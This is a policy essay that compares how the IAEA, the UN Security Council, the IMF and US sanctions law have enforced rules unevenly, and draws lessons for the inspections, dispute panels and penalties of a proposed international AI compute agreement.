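In Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009), the journalist Gareth Porter argues that political favour explains why the IAEA treated South Korea and Iran differently. He says South Korea had admitted every kind of violation that inspectors had found in Iran up to 2003, and that their laser work was similar in scale, since Iran had used 8 kilograms of uranium metal and South Korea 3.5. The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) blamed the resolution on "pressure by certain powers". Porter's comparison of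 the laser work is reasonable, but South Korea had nothing like Iran's centrifuge programme.

Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA inspections, had no doubt that Iran was guilty. But in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* (2009), he also says that political considerations played "a dominant role" in sparing South Korea. South Korea was taking part in the talks about North Korea's nuclear weapons, and reporting it would have been embarrassing when the Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were much worse. South Korea's lenient treatment then probably helped Egypt.

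Politics had also helped delay a finding against Iran. The director general reported its breaches in November 2003, but Iran had just promised France, Germany and Britain that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections. The three countries had indicated that the Board should be able to resolve the matter if Iran kept its word. The Board made its finding almost two years later, the month after Iran restarted uranium conversion, a step that prepares uranium for enrichment. Iran's behaviour in the negotiations had changed by then, while the old breaches were the same as in 2003.

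There were still good reasons to treat Iran more severely. Its programme was larger, it had concealed the work systematically, and a military purpose was plausible. Goldschmidt accepts that nothing similar was known about South Korea or Egypt. Diplomats at the IAEA considered Egypt's breaches minor even compared with South Korea's, according to Al Arabiya's *IAEA finds high-enriched uranium traces in Egypt*.

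These differences justify a heavier penalty for Iran, but they don't explain why the Board didn't find South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance. The Board had already shown that it could find a state in noncompliance without punishing it. Libya admitted to a secret nuclear weapons programme, which was far worse than anything known about South Korea. In March 2004 the Board found Libya in noncompliance, praised it for cooperating and reported it to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Security Council imposed no penalty, and the US lifted sanctions on Libya soon afterwards. The Board had treated Romania similarly in 1992, after its new government disclosed that the old regime had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium.

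Goldschmidt recommends treating South Korea and Egypt the same way, even retrospectively. He would also count every special report on a country as a report of noncompliance unless the report said otherwise. The Belfer Center thinks the Board and the director general need flexibility to distinguish technical lapses from wilful cheating. Flexibility seems more useful in choosing the response than in deciding whether a violation happened. If a government discovers and reports that one of its companies exceeded a compute limit, an AI council should be able to record a violation without imposing a penalty. Otherwise the council will be tempted to call the same conduct a violation only when a rival does it.

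One objection to automatic findings is that the agency's staff might avoid writing special reports. Goldschmidt considered this unlikely, because a cover-up could destroy the agency's credibility. But a few months later, Goldschmidt (2009) complained in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* that the staff seemed reluctant to report fully on that country. They had found more undeclared material there after the 2005 report, and particles of highly enriched uranium in 2007, but had not promptly told the Board. Goldschmidt saw no sign that Egypt had a policy of concealment. ElBaradei was Egyptian, which proves nothing, but a rule handing such cases to a deputy would have protected both him and the agency.

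### The finding of June 2025

The Board found Iran in noncompliance again on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, and two members didn't vote. The finding concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. The agency's staff had concluded that the material came from a secret programme that Iran ran until the early 2000s, but Iran still had a duty to account for it.

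Western governments had chosen when to press the matter. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), an American think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, complained that the US and its European partners reportedly did not plan to seek a new censure that September, even though Iran had ignored the Board's June demands. The institute (2025) then called for both a finding and a report to the Security Council, but the Board made the finding and left the report for later.

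Israel attacked Iran the day after the finding. *How the US and Israel Used Rafael Grossi to Hijack the IAEA*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, calls the finding a pretext for war and says it passed by "a slim majority". Nineteen of the 35 members voted for it, which is just over half, but more than six times as many as voted against. Iran hadn't accounted for the uranium, so the attack doesn't show that the finding was wrong, but it shows why a state might fight a finding that carries no penalty of its own.

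### How voting rules change the result

| Decision | Members | Votes needed to go ahead | Who can block it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board: noncompliance finding | 35 | More for than against, ignoring abstentions | Nobody |
| Security Council: sanctions or force | 15 | 9, with no permanent member against | Any of the 5 permanent members |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: challenge inspection | 41 | None, but 31 votes can stop it | Nobody |
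| MIRI draft: challenge inspection | 2 at first | Both | The US or China |
| 2015 Iran deal: restoring UN sanctions | 15 | None, but 9 votes with no permanent member against can stop it | Nobody |

The two Iran votes show how much the voting rule matters. The IAEA Board would have adopted both findings even if every abstaining state had voted against them, by 22 to 13 in 2005 and 19 to 14 in 2025. Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* reports that India's vote in favor in 2005 surprised observers, who linked it to India's new relationship with the US. India's vote made the majority look broader, but the resolution would have passed without it.

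If the Board had needed two-thirds of all its members, or 24 votes, neither finding would have passed. If the five permanent members of the Security Council could have vetoed findings, the 2005 finding would still have passed, because Russia and China abstained, but the 2025 finding would have failed. Under a rule that let findings stand unless three-quarters of the members objected, both would have stood easily. Governments might have voted differently under other rules, though, because a state that knows its vote won't change the outcome can abstain to avoid offending anyone.

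Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection requested by a member goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. The accuser therefore doesn't need allies to get the inspection approved, and it happens even if the council is deadlocked. Stopping it takes 31 votes.

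No member has ever requested such an inspection, so the rule is untested. Even when inspections are hard to block, a government may be unwilling to request one because it fears that the inspectors will find nothing, that it will have to reveal how it got its information, or that the accused will demand an inspection in return.

### Challenge inspections under the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they reversed the voting rule. Any member may request an inspection, and the Executive Council must then approve it by consensus. If the US suspects a hidden data centre in China, China can block the inspection by withholding its vote. The US can likewise block an inspection of itself, and either country can protect a partner. Brazil has no vote, even if the site is in Brazil.

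The veto has some merit, because neither power would like to open a military laboratory whenever its main rival asked, and both would already have inspectors in each other's declared data centres. A refusal would also be some evidence of a violation, though perhaps not much. Suppose the US thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese site is illegal. If China would refuse to open an illegal site 90 per cent of the time and a legal but secret one 50 per cent of the time, a refusal would raise that probability to only 31 per cent (0.18 ÷ 0.58).

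The US would then have to decide what to do based on its own intelligence. The draft allows a member with credible evidence to act against a dangerous project, as a last resort, even if the council has made no finding. So if a veto blocks an inspection, the accuser can still act, but it has to judge the case alone, with worse evidence than an inspection would have provided.

The draft also limits how inspections work:

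- The accused state must admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. In the meantime, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. This is much faster than the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives the accused up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country. A day is probably too short to remove a thousand chips unnoticed, but it is long enough to stop a training run, wipe the records and send the model elsewhere over a network. The US and China would have even more warning, because they would learn of the request before voting on it.
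- The cap of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country, which the council can change, protects smaller countries from harassment. It adds little for the US and China, which can veto even the first.
- Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. This helps to keep out spies, and the technical body would maintain lists of acceptable people in advance. But the draft doesn't seem to stop an accused state from rejecting every competent candidate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention a state may object to names beforehand, but not once it has been told that an inspection is coming.

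A larger AI council could use the chemical weapons rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. On a council of 15, that would take 12 votes. If the accuser and the accused were both members and neither could vote, 12 of the other 13 would have to agree. To discourage harassment, the agreement could limit how many inspections each accuser may request in a year. The US and China would find the rule hard to accept, but it would also give each of them a reliable way to inspect the other.

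### Reversing the veto: snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied a similar idea to sanctions. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the Security Council lifted its sanctions. The US and its European partners worried that if Iran cheated, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore them, so the negotiators designed a procedure called snapback.

Any state taking part in the deal could notify the Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. Sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, and the other members had no veto over their return.

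This gave whoever started the procedure a great deal of power. The US tried to use it in 2020, two years after President Trump had withdrawn from the deal. The US was a poor judge of Iran's compliance because it had stopped complying itself, but it argued that the Council's resolution still named it as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen members disagreed, and the attempt failed.

France, Germany and Britain, which were still in the deal, began the procedure on 28 August 2025. Their right to do so was due to expire in October. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only 4 votes, with 9 against and 2 abstentions, so it failed without a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed a six-month delay, which failed by the same margin. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

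Russia and China rejected the result. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not properly followed its dispute procedure. The first complaint had some basis, since the Europeans had kept sanctions on Iran that they were due to lift in 2023. The Europeans replied that Iran had by then been violating the deal for years. In October, Russia, China and Iran declared that the resolution endorsing the deal had expired, along with the sanctions procedure.

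Snapback worked as designed, because neither Russia nor China could stop the sanctions from returning. But it couldn't make these two permanent members apply sanctions they considered illegal. In an AI agreement, a reversed veto would be easier to defend if it could start only after an independent panel had found a violation. The accused state's friends might still refuse to cooperate, but they would have to reject the panel's finding and not just a rival's accusation.

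### The MIRI draft's dispute procedure

Under Article XI of the draft, a member with a concern first notifies the council, the director-general and the state it suspects. The suspected state must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the maximum that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If this doesn't resolve the matter, the council can ask the technical body for more information, hold closed sessions with experts and recommend a solution.

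If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action by members. The same procedure covers complaints that a member has misused its right to take such action. Scher and colleagues hope that members will wait for a ruling if the process is fast enough.

The draft sets deadlines for the accused but apparently none for the council. A state with an ally on the council could answer on time, on the fifth day, and still delay a ruling for months, while a large training run might be over in weeks. The bigger problem is that findings, like inspections, need consensus, so the procedure can work only against countries that neither power protects.

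The obvious remedy is to make interested states abstain, which has precedents but can't work on a council with only two members. Besides the rule for chemical weapons inspections, the UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement. The Charter doesn't require this for votes on sanctions or force, and members have often ignored the requirement even where it applies. On a two-member council, if China accused the US and only the US abstained, China would decide alone, and if both abstained, nobody would be left to decide.

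An arbitration panel would avoid this problem. Agreements between the IAEA and its members already allow arbitration over many disputes, though not over a Board finding that the agency can't verify a state's compliance. The World Trade Organization goes further. Under the trade system before it, the losing country could block a ruling against itself, but since 1995 a ruling stands unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it.

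Great powers can still obstruct such a court. The US blocked new appointments to the WTO's appeals body, which by December 2019 had too few judges to hear cases. A country that loses a dispute can now leave it unresolved by appealing to a body that doesn't function. Members of an AI agreement should therefore choose judges before any dispute arises and let them serve until replacements are appointed. Each side could pick one judge from a list approved by all members, and a third could be drawn by lot. The panel would have a fixed time, say two weeks, to decide whether the state had broken the rule. The council would then decide only how to respond.

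Judges would also need to see secret evidence, which governments may refuse to share. An accused great power could also ignore an unfavourable ruling, as Russia and China did with snapback. Even so, a panel would make it harder for either power to present its own verdict as one that other countries share, and it would give a falsely accused state a place to clear its name.

Publishing the reasons for a decision would help, no matter who decides. The IAEA chairman's statement on South Korea gave three: the quantities were small, the government had taken corrective action, and the experiments seemed to have stopped. Others could then test whether the same reasons would excuse a country with fewer allies. In a case about compute, the judges should publish at least the estimated number of operations, the margin of error and the standard of proof they used. They could put intelligence sources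 in a confidential annex for the parties and any later reviewers to check.

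## Imposing sanctions evenly

A finding that a state has broken an AI agreement matters little unless other governments penalize the state for it. Short of using force, they do this with sanctions, which range from withdrawing the benefits of the agreement to cutting the violator off from trade and banks. Almost every sanction also hurts someone other than the violator, and governments are more willing to accept that harm to punish some countries than others.

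### Who pays for each penalty

| Penalty | Example | Who pays besides the target | What an enforcer may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of treaty benefits | Barring a state from the coalition's computing clusters | Almost nobody | Computing time for its own users |
| Export ban | Stopping sales of AI chips | Chipmakers and their suppliers | A competitor falls behind |
| Import ban | Refusing the target's AI services | Customers | Less competition for its own companies |
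| Financial sanctions | Freezing assets, blocking bank loans | Banks and creditors | Usually little, unless it keeps the assets |
| Secondary sanctions | Penalising a foreign company that trades with the target | Countries that never agreed to the sanctions | Control over other countries' trade |

A coalition loses little by withdrawing treaty benefits, so it has little excuse for doing so selectively. But withdrawal deters cheating only if members have received benefits they would miss. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that states with civil nuclear programmes are no more likely than others to seek nuclear weapons, partly because the programmes make them more vulnerable to sanctions. Similarly, a country that does its medical research on the coalition's computing clusters could lose access to them if it cheated.

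Secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign companies for doing business with the target country, are the easiest to abuse. In May 2018 President Trump took the US out of the Iran nuclear deal and began restoring sanctions, including secondary ones, even though international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. The French oil company Total gave up its share of a large Iranian gas project, despite France's opposition to the American decision and an EU rule forbidding its companies to obey the sanctions. Total needed American banks and investors more than Iranian gas, so the US could act on its own judgment of Iran and make Total comply.

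An AI coalition might still need secondary sanctions, since a ban on chip sales achieves little if a dealer in a third country can resell the chips. The coalition could limit abuse of these sanctions by penalising only trade that supplies a violation, and only after an independent panel has found that the violation occurred.

### How uneven punishment weakens deterrence

Some invented numbers show what happens when an enforcer punishes rivals more often than friends. The cost that a state expects from cheating is

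expected cost = chance of detection × chance of punishment once detected × size of the penalty

Suppose inspectors detect 60 per cent of violations and the penalty is 100 units. If the enforcer punishes 90 per cent of a rival's detected violations, the rival's expected penalty is 54 (0.6 × 0.9 × 100). If it punishes only 20 per cent of a friend's, the friend's expected penalty is 12. A violation that would gain either of them 30 units will therefore tempt only the friend.

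The enforcer could try a harsher penalty, but it would have to exceed 150 to deter the friend. The rival would then face an expected penalty of over 135, far more than necessary. The enforcer would do better to punish both 55 per cent of the time, the average of 90 and 20. Each would then face an expected penalty of 33, enough to deter both, and the enforcer would punish no more often on average.

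Lifting sanctions early can do as much damage as not punishing at all. Suppose the penalty of 100 consists of ten months of sanctions, with each month adding 10. If the enforcer always punishes the friend but lifts the sanctions after three months, the friend's expected penalty is 18, still too little to deter it.

The rival may also stop complying if it expects punishment whatever it does. If it sees a 30 per cent chance of suffering the full penalty even when it obeys the rule, cheating raises its expected penalty by only 24, from 30 to 54. That is less than the 30 it gains from the violation, so it cheats.

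All of this assumes that governments can put a rough value on a violation. A government that thinks its survival depends on leading in AI would value a secret training run at much more than 30, and sanctions alone probably couldn't stop that government from going ahead.

### Which nuclear programmes drew sanctions

The nuclear record offers a rough test of whether states with the right friends escape punishment. Kaplow's conference paper *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations* pairs each possible enforcer with each state that had nuclear weapons or was developing them, for every year from 1957 to 2001, giving 30,652 observations. In about 0.6 per cent of them, the enforcer threatened or imposed sanctions to deny the target strategic materials.

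Kaplow scored each state's support for nonproliferation according to which of 22 nuclear agreements it had joined. He then looked at the pairs in which his model gave sanctions at least a small chance (more than 1 per cent). Among these, a target with a strong treaty record was about 9 percentage points less likely to face sanctions in a given year than one with a weak record. ("Strong" and "weak" here mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

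States also imposed fewer sanctions on targets whose treaty records or UN votes were similar to their own. Kaplow's coefficients imply that a one-point rise in voting similarity, on a scale that normally runs from −1 to 1, cut the odds of sanctions by 40 to 60 per cent. An alliance with a nuclear power made a clear difference in only one of his four models of sanctions, so political closeness seems to have mattered more than a formal alliance.

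Part of this has a respectable explanation. Kaplow suggests that a state with a good treaty record may give in to diplomatic pressure alone, and may be less dangerous if it doesn't. An enforcer that goes easy on such a state resembles a judge who is lenient with a first offender. The effect of UN votes is harder to defend this way, because most of those votes have nothing to do with nuclear weapons.

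With other factors held constant, NPT members' odds of facing sanctions were roughly four to eight times those of non-members. This fits the idea that governments punish broken promises more readily than bad behaviour by states that never made any promises. But an AI treaty would be less attractive if joining and cheating left a state worse off than never joining.

The study has several weaknesses. Sanctions for strategic materials were imposed on only 11 states, and the response to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998 partly drove at least one of the results (democracies sanctioning democracies). States may also join nuclear agreements because they are already friendly with the countries that promote them, so the treaty score may partly measure friendship. Secrecy is a smaller worry, since Kaplow got the same results when he counted only programmes that had run for several years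 and were more likely to be known. His findings are good evidence that enforcement was selective, but weaker evidence about the motive.

### Threats that never had to be carried out

A list of sanctioned states can mislead because it leaves out the states that threats deterred. The political scientist Miller (2014) attributes much of the decline in nuclear proliferation to American threats against countries that depended on the US. These threats became much more believable after Congress passed laws in the 1970s that required penalties for countries seeking nuclear weapons.

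Miller tested this argument in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), using worldwide statistics from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that once the threat of sanctions was credible, countries that relied heavily on American trade, aid or military protection were less likely to start a weapons programme. Nearly a dozen countries started one between 1960 and 1980, but according to Brown University's profile of his research, *Nicholas Miller*, only Iran and Iraq did so afterwards, and neither depended much on the US.

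Sanctions that the US actually imposed succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases once a nuclear programme was under way, according to *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of Miller's later book. But states that go ahead despite a credible threat of sanctions have usually decided that they want the bomb even if they are sanctioned. South Korea and Taiwan gave in because they had started their programmes before Congress acted and hadn't expected such a strong reaction.

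Julia Macdonald points out in the same reviews that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also began to restrict exports in the 1970s, so some countries may have held back because they couldn't buy what they needed. Andrew Coe argues that Miller neglects the Soviet Union's part in restraining its own allies. Coe also doubts Miller's view that rewards work less well than sanctions. He thinks American offers to France and Pakistan failed because both countries expected to get the benefits anyway.

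The list of states an enforcer has punished is a biased sample for judging whether it enforces evenly. Suppose an AI coalition threatens every country equally, and its allies comply because they need its chips. Only rivals will violate the agreement and suffer sanctions, even though the coalition favoured nobody. An auditor would also need to see the threats the coalition made in private.

Miller's argument also implies that sanctions work best against countries that depend on the enforcer and worst against self-sufficient rivals. This is awkward for the enforcer, because the dependent countries are often the partners it would least like to punish.

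### Shorter penalties for well-connected borrowers

Favouritism can enter after a penalty has begun, as it can at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends to governments in financial trouble on condition that they reform their economies. Stone (2004), in *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa*, studied monthly data on 53 African countries from 1990 to 2000. When a borrower misses its targets, the IMF usually suspends its loan automatically. The Executive Board, which represents the member governments, must then approve any resumption and can soften the conditions.

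Stone therefore compared the length of each suspension with three signs of a country's influence over the US, France or Britain: foreign aid from the US, membership in French or British postcolonial institutions, and voting at the UN. Countries with influential patrons suffered shorter suspensions. They were also suspended more often, because they broke their conditions more often.

Counting penalties could therefore give the wrong impression. If the IMF suspended a well-connected country five times for two months each and another country once for a year, the first would look more harshly treated. But it would have lost access to loans for only ten months, and it would have learned that each violation brings little punishment.

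Stone found that IMF enforcement was weakest where powerful governments watched most closely, and concluded that those governments were interfering. Some economists had blamed the IMF's staff, who may want to lend as much as possible, but if staff were the problem, closer scrutiny should have made enforcement stricter. Stone recommended making the IMF more independent. Closer supervision by the same governments would probably have made the problem worse.

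Leniency can have better motives, such as fear that cutting off a fragile government will bring it down. Stone found no sign that a suspended loan or the absence of one made coups more likely. But his estimates imply that cabinet governments in that position fell at about twice the rate of others, so the fear isn't baseless. (Weak governments may also find it harder to meet the IMF's conditions in the first place.)

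Stone's study has limits as evidence about treaties. The IMF withdraws a benefit when it suspends a loan, which is easier than organising an embargo. Stone also inferred the length of suspensions partly from records of when the IMF paid out money, and filled gaps in the economic data statistically. Even so, Africa was a hard test for his theory, because few of its countries had much influence over the great powers in the 1990s.

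### India, Pakistan and Israel

American law on nuclear sanctions limits the president's discretion. The harshest of the laws, the Glenn Amendment, applies when a country other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states tests or receives a nuclear device. The US must then end most aid, arms sales and government credit to that country, stop American banks from lending to its government, ban exports of certain technology to it, and oppose loans to it from international institutions. Highsmith, who worked on nuclear sanctions for 28 years as a State Department lawyer, writes in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?* (2023) that the president can't waive these penalties unless Congress passes a new law.

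India tested nuclear devices in May 1998, and Pakistan followed a little over two weeks later. President Clinton imposed sanctions on both within days. In July Congress exempted credit for food exports, in time for American farmers to bid for a Pakistani wheat order. In October it let the president waive many of the other sanctions for a year, and Clinton did so in November. In September 2001, when he needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, President Bush lifted the remaining test-related sanctions on both countries, though neither had given up its weapons.

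The same law hurt Pakistan more than India. Pakistan relied more on foreign loans and had to freeze foreign-currency bank accounts after its nuclear test. Clinton's waiver in November let the US support IMF lending to Pakistan, partly to prevent a default. Highsmith says the loss of foreign investment and other economic damage lasted well beyond the sanctions in both countries.

Pakistan's earlier history is stronger evidence of self-serving enforcement, because its nuclear programme kept advancing while the American response went up and down:

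- In 1979 the US cut off aid because Pakistan was building an enrichment plant. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US resumed aid in the early 1980s to get Pakistan's help against them.
- A law of 1985 made aid depend on the president certifying each year that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Presidents Reagan and Bush did so until 1989.
- In 1990, a year after the last Soviet troops left Afghanistan, Bush declined to certify this, and most aid stopped.

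Intelligence about the programme had also become more alarming by 1990, so the Soviet withdrawal may not explain the whole change. But the timing is very unlikely to have been a coincidence.

The US has never sanctioned Israel for its nuclear weapons. Legal differences could explain this, since Israel has never openly tested a weapon, and its main foreign help came from France before Congress passed the laws of the 1970s. But the US also helped keep Israel's nuclear status unclear. In 1969 President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding. As historians have reconstructed it, Israel would neither test nor announce a weapon, and the US would stop pressing it to join the NPT. Ten years later, a formal finding that Israel had caused the double flash over the southern oceans would have put its American aid at risk.

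Shymanska (2018), in *The "Double Standard" of Nonproliferation*, compared the treatment of countries that began nuclear programmes after 1964. She found that the US tended to excuse democracies, especially those aligned with it, and to pressure most autocracies. Shymanska considers this strategic policy rather than mere bias. Sparing useful partners is still self-serving enforcement, even if it makes sense for the US. But the US also pressured South Korea and Taiwan, so partnership didn't always protect a country.

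### Would the US punish an ally today?

Highsmith considers what would happen if a friendly country such as South Korea sought the bomb. Leaving the NPT and ending inspections would be enough to trigger a ban on American government arms sales, which the president could not waive. Nuclear trade, foreign aid and export credit would also stop unless the president waived those penalties. A nuclear test would trigger the full Glenn Amendment sanctions as well.

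The president would still have ways to limit the effect of the penalties. The US could veto sanctions at the UN, or never ask for the return of nuclear equipment it had supplied. Ending foreign aid would also have little effect on most allies, because they don't receive any. But relief from the penalties that would hurt most, those on arms and finance, would have to come from Congress, which might refuse, delay or agree only in part.

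The US therefore seems likely to punish an ally that tested a weapon, but quite unlikely to do so for long. The ally might reasonably expect something similar to what happened in 1998, when Congress began to grant relief from sanctions within two months.

### Designing penalties in advance

An automatic penalty applies as soon as someone establishes a violation, with no further decision to punish. The enforcer therefore commits to the penalty before knowing who the violator will be. Under the Glenn Amendment, President Clinton had to sanction India for its 1998 nuclear tests, although he had been hoping for better relations.

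Even when a penalty is mandatory, a government may avoid imposing it by not making the finding that triggers it. American law requires cutting off most aid to a country after a military coup against an elected government. When Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the Obama administration decided it didn't have to say whether a coup had taken place. The yearly certifications for Pakistan had offered a similar way out. An AI agreement should therefore let an independent panel's finding trigger the penalty, so that states that would be hurt by imposing it can't block it by staying silent.

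The MIRI draft leaves sanctions to the Executive Council's discretion. This lets the council take account of unusual facts, but states can't know in advance what a violation will cost. Graduated penalties could give both predictability and some flexibility. A schedule might look like this:

| Violation | Automatic penalty | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental overrun that the state reports itself | Extra monitoring | Inspectors confirm that the run has stopped |
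| Overrun that inspectors discover | Loss of access to the coalition's clusters | The state has accounted for the missing chip-hours |
| Hidden cluster | No new AI chips from any member | Inspectors have counted the chips and secured them |
| Repeated or continuing violation | Wider trade and financial sanctions | Inspectors find no violation for a year |

Under such a schedule, a rich state could choose to break the rules and accept the known penalties. Penalties should therefore rise steeply for repeated offences. The early steps must also come quickly, and the state would have to stop the run at once, whatever penalty followed.

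Some waivers will be necessary, for example if a chip ban would shut down hospitals. Each waiver should state its reasons in writing, expire after a fixed time such as 90 days, and be open to any country that meets the same conditions. The exception that nuclear exporters made for India in 2008 failed the last requirement because it applied only to India. Members with a large commercial interest in the outcome, whether as the target's suppliers or its competitors, shouldn't vote on the waiver.

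Compensating states for lost trade would make it easier for them to sanction a friend or a valuable customer. Under Article 50 of the UN Charter, a state that suffers special economic problems from UN sanctions may consult the Security Council but has no right to compensation. When the UN imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, donors led by the US raised billions of dollars for Egypt, Turkey and Jordan, which had lost trade. These donors could decide whom to help and on what terms, and donors with that choice could use compensation to reward loyal allies. To prevent this, an AI coalition could collect money from members in advance and pay it out by formula, such as half of each state's lost exports above an agreed amount.

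The conditions for lifting a sanction need as much protection from politics as the conditions for imposing it. In *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the American think tank CNAS, Miller argues that the US has undermined its threats by punishing countries that limited their nuclear programmes. Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, but severe sanctions stayed in place. Libya gave up its programmes in 2003, and eight years later the US backed the air campaign that helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. Governments that see such cases may conclude that complying won't protect them.

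Miller suggests giving Congress a chance to vote against a deal at the start, so that later politicians are less likely to break it. Bell (2023) similarly attributes the long-term credibility of US nonproliferation promises to agreement between American politicians. Miller also wants sanctions relief to be prompt and not to depend on unrelated disputes. AI sanctions could lapse automatically once inspectors certified that the target had met the published conditions, unless the independent panel found a new violation. The target's enemies would then need evidence of a new violation to keep the sanctions, and its friends couldn't end them early.

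### What review adds: the Kadi case

Much of the burden of AI sanctions would fall on companies and individuals, such as a chip dealer accused of supplying a hidden cluster. They too need a way to challenge accusations against them. In October 2001 a UN committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of people linked to al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, as UN members had to do, but nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

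Kadi sued, and in 2008 the European Court of Justice annulled the EU measure against him. It held that the EU had violated his rights to a defence, to effective judicial review and to property. The EU then gave him a short summary of the reasons and kept his assets frozen. He sued again, and in 2013 the court ruled for him because some of the allegations were too vague and the EU had produced no evidence to support the others.

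By then he was no longer on the list. In 2009 the Security Council had created the office of the Ombudsperson, an independent official who reviews requests to leave the al-Qaeda list. The Ombudsperson gathers information from governments, questions the person who made the request, and gives the committee a recommendation. Since 2011 a recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless every member of the committee votes to keep the name or one of them refers the case to the Security Council. The committee removed Kadi in October 2012 after such a review.

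The court could strike down only the EU's measures, but the Ombudsperson's recommendation led to Kadi's removal from the list that every UN member must apply. The government that accused someone can't keep the name on the list by itself, so it has a reason to produce evidence that convinces others. But it can withhold secret evidence from the Ombudsperson, and it can refer the case to the Security Council, where a permanent member can use its veto. The Ombudsperson has no power over other UN lists, such as the one for North Korea.

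The Kadi case also shows that a lack of review can weaken enforcement. European governments had to choose between their duty to the UN and the rulings of their own court. An AI coalition could face the same conflict if it sanctioned companies without a hearing. Its reviews would also have to be much faster than Kadi's, because he waited eleven years and an AI company without access to chips or banks might fail within one. The coalition could freeze a company's chip purchases immediately to stop a suspected violation, then give the company a summary of the evidence within days and a ruling within two months.

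### Could anyone sanction the US or China?

Because the US and China could each veto sanctions under the MIRI draft, each would have to penalise the other on its own. Both have the means to do so. China, for example, dominates the processing of rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on them, then suspended most of the controls a few weeks later as part of a trade truce with the US. Both governments are used to lifting such penalties in exchange for concessions on other matters, so the penalties are unreliable as punishments for breaking an AI rule.

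The strongest threat either country can make is to leave the agreement and resume racing. That may deter a major violation, but it is hardly credible as a response to a training run 20 per cent over the ceiling, because resuming the race would also endanger the country that made the threat.

Smaller members could in theory punish a great power together. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan manufactures most of the best AI chips, and South Korea supplies much of their memory. But all three rely on the US for security and sell a great deal to China. This dependence puts them at a disadvantage under Miller's reasoning, because a great power can threaten them with greater harm than they can threaten in return.

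A favourable ruling wouldn't solve this problem by itself. The Caribbean state of Antigua and Barbuda won a case at the World Trade Organization against American restrictions on online gambling. In 2007 arbitrators capped its retaliation at $21 million a year, which it could take by suspending protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua hasn't done so, and the US has kept the restrictions.

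A deposit might work better, because nobody would have to impose a new penalty on a great power. The US and China could each place a large stock of AI chips in data centres in a third country, where their own companies could use them for permitted work. If the independent panel found a violation, the host would cut off the violator's access to some of its chips, and the number would depend on how serious the violation was. The computing time the violator lost should go to members outside the dispute, so that the accuser wouldn't benefit.

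A deposit would also have weaknesses. A great power could pressure the host country, so dividing the chips among several countries would be safer. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so both governments would have to keep replacing them. The deposit could cover violations too small to justify ending the agreement, but a government that expected a decisive advantage from cheating would probably be willing to lose it.

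## One state's export controls as enforcement

The US has restricted other countries' access to AI chips since 2022 without a treaty. These controls enforce American policy, not an international limit, since China never agreed to keep its AI below a level set by the US. Under the MIRI draft, members would also normally refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement, so the American record gives some idea of how one of the most likely enforcers would behave.

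### How a chip control works

Governments can withhold chips more easily than anything else AI development needs. Algorithms are easy to copy and most countries can generate electricity, but very few companies can make the best chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The companies that manufacture them or supply the memory and machinery are mainly in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so no country controls every step. The US comes closest, because its export controls also cover many goods made abroad. But cutting off a country's supply doesn't affect chips already delivered, and it gives that country a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

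The basic tool is the licence. Before exporting an advanced chip, the seller has to check how powerful it is, where it is going, who is buying it and what the buyer will do with it. If the rules require a licence, the seller applies to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Officials may start from a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial or, in case-by-case review, no presumption. The strictest rules apply to Macau and to the countries under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts these at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The rules also cover these countries' companies abroad, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia counts as Chinese.

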